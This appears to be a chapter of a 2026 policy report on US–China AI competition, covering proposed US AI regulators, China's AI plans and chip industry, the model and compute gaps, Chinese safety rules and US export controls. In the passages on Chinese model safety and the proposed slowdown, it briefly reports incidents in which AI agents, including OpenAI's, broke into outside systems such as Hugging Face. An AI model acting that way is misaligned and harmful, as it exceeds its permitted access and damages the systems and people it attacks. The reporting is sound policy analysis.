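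Three proposals in Congress would give the US government a clearer legal basis for its hold over frontier AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

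The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which amounts to licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, so it comes closest to addressing dangers that arise before release.

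A new law would not by itself prevent retaliation. All three regulators would sit in the Commerce Department, which withdrew Fable 5, and a president could pressure them too. The Center for American Progress therefore wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Because an emergency might not leave time for these safeguards, the think tank would still let the president restrict a model temporarily. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, while Commerce acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release.

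## China's state-directed AI programme

The Chinese government steers its AI companies more openly than the US government does. It publishes national plans, invests public money, presses companies to buy Chinese chips and checks chatbots before the public can use them. But private companies build most of China's best models, and some of their leaders say they want to create AGI. Observers disagree about whether the government wants this too. This matters because the argument that the US should race to build AGI depends on a rival already racing or starting soon.

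### Plans, money and chips

China's government uses national plans to set priorities for ministries, local governments and investors. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. According to Chan's 2026 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through US-led export controls, especially in semiconductors.

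National and local governments fund the priorities in these plans. A key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is "embodied AI", which controls robots and other machines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and cities such as Shanghai have issued vouchers that cover part of a company's cost of renting computing power. This support matters most to small firms, because large ones can invest their own money. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years.

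The government also wants developers to use domestic chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent, and Huawei sold about half of them. Officials can stop companies from buying Nvidia chips, but no Chinese chip is as good. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

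Chan compares China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers. The factories aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 silicon wafers a year within one to two years. Their main difficulty is that they cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they have to make several passes with older machines. This spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one.

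### How private the leading developers are

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is also a private company but has taken investment from several city governments. All four are companies rather than ministry laboratories, and their managers decide what to train and when to release it.

Chinese AI companies are still much more exposed to the state than American ones. In 2020 regulators stopped a huge share sale by Ant Group, the payments company Jack Ma founded, shortly after he criticised them in public. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed. Wang argues that the heads of DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi can never forget what happened to Ma. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued the government, but a Chinese founder who did the same could not expect an independent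 court to side with him.

The links between Chinese companies and the armed forces are hard to judge from public disputes, because there are so few. Segal describes a comprehensive plan of "military-civil fusion", developed over the past decade, to speed the flow of technologies such as AI to the People's Liberation Army. A 2017 law also obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so the state can demand help from almost any developer. It may not need to do so often, because Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone, including the army, can download.

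Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also needed the internet regulator's consent. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules let the state keep a chatbot off the market, but they exempt systems that companies develop and use without offering them to the public. Like the American framework, they therefore would not cover a dangerous model that its developer had kept in-house.

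### The gap in models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

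Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

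Others thought the headline results made the model look better than it was. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He noted that all its scores came from running it at maximum effort, and he expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the latest leading models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI had earlier estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported.

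Part of the disagreement comes from how people count the months. New models appear at irregular intervals, and two models rarely have the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the American model that scored just below it and four months behind the one that scored just above. A smooth line through the American scores passes 105 in March, which gives a gap of six months. scaling01 prefers this last method.

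Direct comparisons of scores make the gap look small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record. As with Abiri's figures, a small gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months and with stronger, unreleased American systems.

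By November the gap seemed more likely to widen than to close. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said it could be up to nine months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had missed its planned November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. These details come from anonymous sources.

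### The gap in computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026. Parrack (2026) put it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought.

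Researchers usually compare the computing power of different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure probably overstates the performance of Chinese hardware, because weaker software keeps many chips from getting near their peak speed. Estimates of China's total computing power can also be too low, because smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres are easy to miss.

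Individual data centres are easier to check. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, using satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. AI servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough upper limit on how much power the chips can use. Four buildings had dense cooling and could together supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the equipment was running.

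To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye combined the power figures with estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They concluded that three buildings were operating, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

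Horinger probably has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate ranges from 3 to 12 per cent and assumes that the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A secret site is possible, but a large one would need a lot of power and cooling, and Huawei would have to find the chips for it.

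China has no shortage of electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to Wang. Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips and has switched on part of it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power supporting Horinger's working chips at 170 megawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's computing power. It would also require more than 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

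China's chip shortage is likely to continue. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

### How Chinese developers stay close

Chinese developers have kept the gap to months despite having a seventh or a ninth of the compute, partly by building models that need less compute to train and run. They rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only a small part of a large model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed to relate each word to all the others, and Moonshot stores one of its models in low-precision numbers that take up less memory. American companies use some of the same methods, but Chan thinks these techniques are more central to Chinese research because compute is so scarce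 there.

Distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign computers have also helped Chinese laboratories. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that these laboratories have published real innovations, which American researchers recognise. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation still matters a good deal to at least one leading developer.

DeepSeek's plans show how far Chinese hardware can replace American chips. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). The chips are for inference, or running finished models for users.

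Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and faults can interrupt them all. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If that is right, domestic hardware can already train very large models, though these may not be frontier models.

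### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

Chan says Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and are not trying to achieve AGI. In his view, they are racing to make models efficient, get people to use them, and put them into machines. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* presents a similar view and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn. The Union is an American advocacy group that favours cooperation with China.

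Other analysts think the competition is mainly about AGI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people who follow every change in chip policy lose sight of the larger goal of developing advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power. On this view, China's effort to build a chip industry at any cost looks like preparation for a sprint to AGI.

The official texts mostly support Chan. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for reaching AGI. However, in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously. The Chinese phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose systems such as chatbots, so this statement alone does not show whether the leadership is pursuing AGI.

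China's planned spending supports the same conclusion. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing infrastructure over five years, or about $106 billion a year. The figure comes from a minor trade site and may be unreliable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But low spending is ambiguous evidence of what a government wants, because a government that cannot get enough good chips has less to spend money on.

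Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. This policy is better evidence of what the government expects from AI, because here it has a choice. If it believed that superintelligence was two or three years away and that the winner would take everything, it would want its best laboratories to have every American chip they could get. The restrictions make sense for a government that expects AI to matter for decades, but they would also make sense for one that expects a long race to AGI and does not want to depend on its rival for supplies.

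China's spending on factory robots could also support a bid for AGI, even if the officials who approved it only wanted better factories. Wang notes that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than building ever larger language models.

Some developers are much more direct about AGI than the government is. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about achieving it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. Such talk attracts investors and researchers, and Alibaba's budget is small relative to its ambition. Even so, a private company could build an unsafe system without its government ever deciding to race.

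This evidence suggests that Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence now but would have much of what it needed to start. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI for factories and hospitals, they may see less to lose from a joint pause than American advocates of racing assume. They could change their minds quickly if AI began to speed up its own development, or if the United States launched a national project.

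A Chinese sprint would probably begin with the state pooling the companies' compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If that counterpart has less than 29 per cent of China's total, a project with all of China's compute would have more than the American company. China could therefore overtake any single American developer in compute while remaining far behind the United States as a whole. The state would not need to move the chips into one place if the data centres were well enough connected, so satellite images might not reveal the change.

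### Safety rules in China

Chinese officials have discussed losing control of AI for several years. Ethical norms written by a government expert committee in 2021 state that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to always remain under human control. The national emergency plan of early 2025 includes AI safety. In September 2025 a standards committee updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks.

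These texts show that the idea is respectable in Beijing, which helps anyone who hopes to negotiate. They are weak safeguards, because they set out principles but do not require a company to stop training when a model fails a test.

The more detailed rules concern what chatbots say. Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly ones such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model that refused to discuss political protest might therefore do quite well even if it gave good advice on growing a dangerous virus.

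Unlike the American system, the Chinese system has a standard that companies can read in advance and officials with years of practice in checking models before release. If the party leadership decided that biological weapons or loss of control were urgent, regulators could add tests for them to the existing procedure.

### How Chinese models compare on safety

According to Chan, CAISI and other investigators have found that Chinese models lag American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to jailbreaks. This worries him because Chinese developers are also working on coding and on agents that can pursue long tasks. Z.ai, under its earlier name, was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signers promised to set limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Differences between companies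 may therefore matter as much as those between the two countries.

Open weights make weak safeguards harder to correct. A company that runs its own model can add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor Beijing can recall the copies. Open models also have defensive uses. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used some to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents.

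The lag therefore gives defenders some warning. If Chinese open models trail American ones by four to nine months, an ability that an American company restricts today may be freely available before the end of next year. That lag is longer than the weeks Washington gained by withdrawing Fable 5. It gives defenders time to repair software, but it helps them much less in preparing for misuse that no update can fix, such as assistance with a biological weapon.

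Chan would like the American and Chinese governments to agree on common safety protocols and share information about suspicious users. An attacker could split a task between the two countries' models so that no single company saw enough to be alarmed, and neither country can detect this by watching only its own developers.

### The Chinese view of a slowdown

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the advance of AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Chinese commentators replied that the proposal's real aim was to contain China. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, collected their views in an article. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, republished it as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) on the day President Trump received Xi in Washington.

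Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

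This is a political position, and the article gives no evidence about the companies' motives, but the position has some basis. Amodei's letter also asked the United States to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation, so Beijing heard a request for restraint together with a plan to keep China behind. Parrack's argument would hardly reassure Chinese readers either. He thinks the United States can slow its research because it would still have a ninefold advantage in compute.

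Ma's prediction is harder to defend. The incidents were real, and OpenAI paused training and scrapped a release because of them, somewhat to its own disadvantage. A company could sincerely fear losing control of AI and also want to stay ahead of China. But as in the moratorium model, the state that is behind has less reason to pause, so Beijing would probably resist the proposal even if it believed in the danger.

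## US controls on exports of AI chips to China

Since October 2022, the US government has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. These controls are part of the reason Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals. They are the most serious attempt so far by one state to slow another's AI programme. Whether they make a catastrophe less likely depends on how much they have slowed China and how both countries respond.

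### Why governments try to control chips

A government trying to hold back a foreign AI programme can restrict chips more easily than research methods, expertise or data. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and anyone can copy data in minutes. Chips are physical goods that officials can count, and the largest data centres each need hundreds of thousands of them. They also become obsolete within a few years, so developers have to keep buying them.

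Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in California.

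Nearly all these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defence. This gives the US government a lot of influence, but it still needs its partners' help. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it to, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older tools.

### How the rules work

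The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits makes the comparison fairer, because many chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long.

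A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and so do some weaker chips. The H200 is well above this threshold, so Nvidia needs a licence to sell it there. Officials used to apply a presumption of denial to chips this powerful, which meant they would normally refuse. Since January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), they have considered applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

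| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Applications to export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and it can send China no more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

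Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. They would achieve little if they covered only American goods, so the United States also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used certain American software or machines, as every advanced factory does. A company that ignored the rule could lose its supply of those machines and their spare parts. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS extended this approach to more foreign-made chipmaking tools and also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

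### From the first controls to the H200

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so V3 is mostly evidence that the first threshold was badly drawn, though some people cite it as proof that the controls failed.

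BIS amended the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It replaced the data-exchange test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Nvidia then produced the H20. The new rule covered chips of the H20's density only if their TPP was at least 2,400, about 30 more than the H20's. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models, and the rule did not measure memory speed.

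The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. About 18 close allies would have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced quantity limits, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models, according to the bureau's summary, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

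The new administration also changed its mind about the H20. It stopped sales in April 2025, agreed in July to resume them, and in August arranged for Nvidia to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. After a meeting with Xi later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they pass through on their way from Taiwan to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

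### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips without importing them. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

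On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them.

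About 760 H200s, or 330 B200s, would reach the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, which is above the limit. A Chinese company could therefore no longer rent enough chips abroad to repeat that training run at the same speed unless its supplier had a licence. It could still rent enough to run a finished model for many customers. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

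The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, as well as companies with American headquarters if their suppliers file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule tightens checks on factories that make chips for outside designers, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

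Remote use of chips will be harder to police than shipments. Customs officers can inspect shipments, but only a data centre's operator can see who is using its chips, and a Chinese developer might rent them through a company registered elsewhere. The rule depends on what suppliers know, so it will work only if they investigate who owns their customers.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

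### Why few H200s reached China

The day after the United States announced the new rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200-type chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason. Most of the evidence suggests that sales were low because of limits set by the Chinese government, not because Chinese companies did not want the chip.

In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was then considering letting companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half the number they had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,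 2026) adds that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what the company reported for the quarter. Some of them may still belong to Nvidia's suppliers or distributors, or the estimate may be too high.

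If it is right, the warehouses in Hong Kong hold more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre, and China's own policy was, at least temporarily, keeping more compute out of Chinese hands than many US controls were. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and had returned to the post by early December.

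### Chinese chip output and smuggling

The controls have clearly limited the chips China can make. The best single measure is Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Kessler gave Congress a lower estimate in June 2025, saying Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch later estimated that about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips had been sold by March 2026, which suggests either that Kessler underestimated Huawei's capacity or that many of the chips were made outside China.

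Many of Huawei's AI chips probably contain dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese factories. In March 2025, CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which had used front companies to hide that it was the customer. Each of Huawei's 910C chips contains two dies, so that is enough for about a million chips before any losses in assembly. Huawei's sales therefore overstate what Chinese factories can do without foreign help. They also show how much damage a single failure of enforcement can do, which is why the November rule tightened the checks on chip factories.

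Smuggling is much harder to measure, because the people who know most about it have reason not to disclose it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used news reports, court cases and market data to estimate how many restricted chips smugglers took into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that much power would run about a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to only about 690,000 H100s. If the true figure is even half that of Nanos and colleagues,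 smugglers have undone a large part of the controls' intended effect. The controls have still made chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies.

### How much of China's lag the controls caused

Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, but there is no good earlier period for comparison. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, so nearly all of the modern competition in chatbots has taken place under those controls.

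In January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year for leading models elsewhere. Over three years, those rates amount to 27-fold growth in China and 125-fold growth elsewhere. The slower growth began almost a year before the first export controls, so the controls cannot be the only cause. Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

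Smaller budgets are another likely reason Chinese companies are behind. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year on AI, while the four largest American spenders planned an average of more than $160 billion each for 2026. On that budget, Alibaba would be far behind even if it could buy any chip. But Chinese companies may budget less because they cannot get good chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

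A rough calculation shows how the two causes might combine. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it takes about nine months to grow by 3.5 times, so a Chinese developer with equally good methods would be nine months behind. If the American company would have twice as much compute even without controls, because it has more money, the lag without controls would be about five months, and the controls would account for the other four.

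Nobody knows what the ratio would have been, but with any plausible figure the controls account for a delay of months rather than years. Chinese developers have recovered some of the lost time through efficient designs and distillation, while Beijing has added to the delay by limiting chip imports. The controls' effect could grow, as Moonshot expects, because overseas chips are now harder to rent.

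Test scores also understate the effect of a chip shortage. A company with a good model but few chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a country with seven times the compute of its rival could run about seven times as many of them, and its lead of a few months could quickly become much longer.

### Buying time for safety

The best safety argument for the controls is that they widen the American lead, and developers with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued. Slower Chinese progress also means that open Chinese models will take longer to match the most dangerous abilities of today's restricted American models. People who think Chinese developers take fewer precautions have another reason to want them to reach those abilities later.

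The government has not promised to use the lead that way. BIS's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology but does not mention loss of control. A lead over China also does not help a developer whose closest rival is another American company. Supporters can point out that OpenAI paused training after the incidents of 2026. Pausing would have been harder with a Chinese company a few weeks behind.

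The controls do much less to prevent misuse. A criminal group needs only a few chips to run an open model, and no export rule will stop it from getting them. A shortage of chips might also make some Chinese models less safe, because safety tests take computing power that a developer could use for training.

### Hostility between the two countries

In the Armstrong model, a wider American lead improves safety only if enmity rises proportionally less than the lead. The controls have plausibly raised enmity. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of memory chips and more chipmaking tools to China, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. Amodei's call for tighter chip controls also helped Chinese commentators dismiss his proposed slowdown as a plan to contain China.

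Defenders of the controls reply that the two countries were rivals long before 2022 and can still make deals. China suspended its ban on the metals in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and Xi visited Washington the following September while most of the chip controls remained in force. This is a fair answer to the claim that the controls make talks impossible, but the controls may still affect what Beijing is willing to agree to.

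The danger of war over Taiwan may be more serious. If China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it would lose less than the United States if fighting destroyed the company's factories. A Chinese leader who feared falling permanently behind in AI might even see their destruction as a way to close the gap. The controls therefore weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war, but they cannot be decisive, because China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan and has many other reasons to avoid one.

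### Leverage and a separate Chinese supply chain

The United States might also use chips to bargain with China, offering more of them in return for limits on dangerous AI development and threatening to withhold them if China broke the agreement. Brundage's enforcement scheme starts with access to chips for this reason.

So far Washington has used this leverage for other purposes. It received 15 per cent of the revenue from the H20 and a 25 per cent tariff on the H200. None of the conditions in the January rule requires a Chinese buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s also makes chips look less valuable as an offer. Chinese companies want the chips, but their government, which would have to sign any agreement, seems to care more about not depending on them.

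Critics argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry, because Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market and Huawei can use the revenue from replacing it to develop better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure for this reason in 2025, though his company had billions of dollars at stake. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that year for selling China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. Chinese buyers also had good reason to look for other suppliers, since Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, blocked them and allowed them again within two years.

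China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan the following year. Unlimited sales of Nvidia chips would probably have slowed this effort by leaving Huawei with fewer customers, but they would not have ended it. The controls on chipmaking tools also directly hinder the effort, and Chinese factories still have no lithography machine as good as ASML's best.

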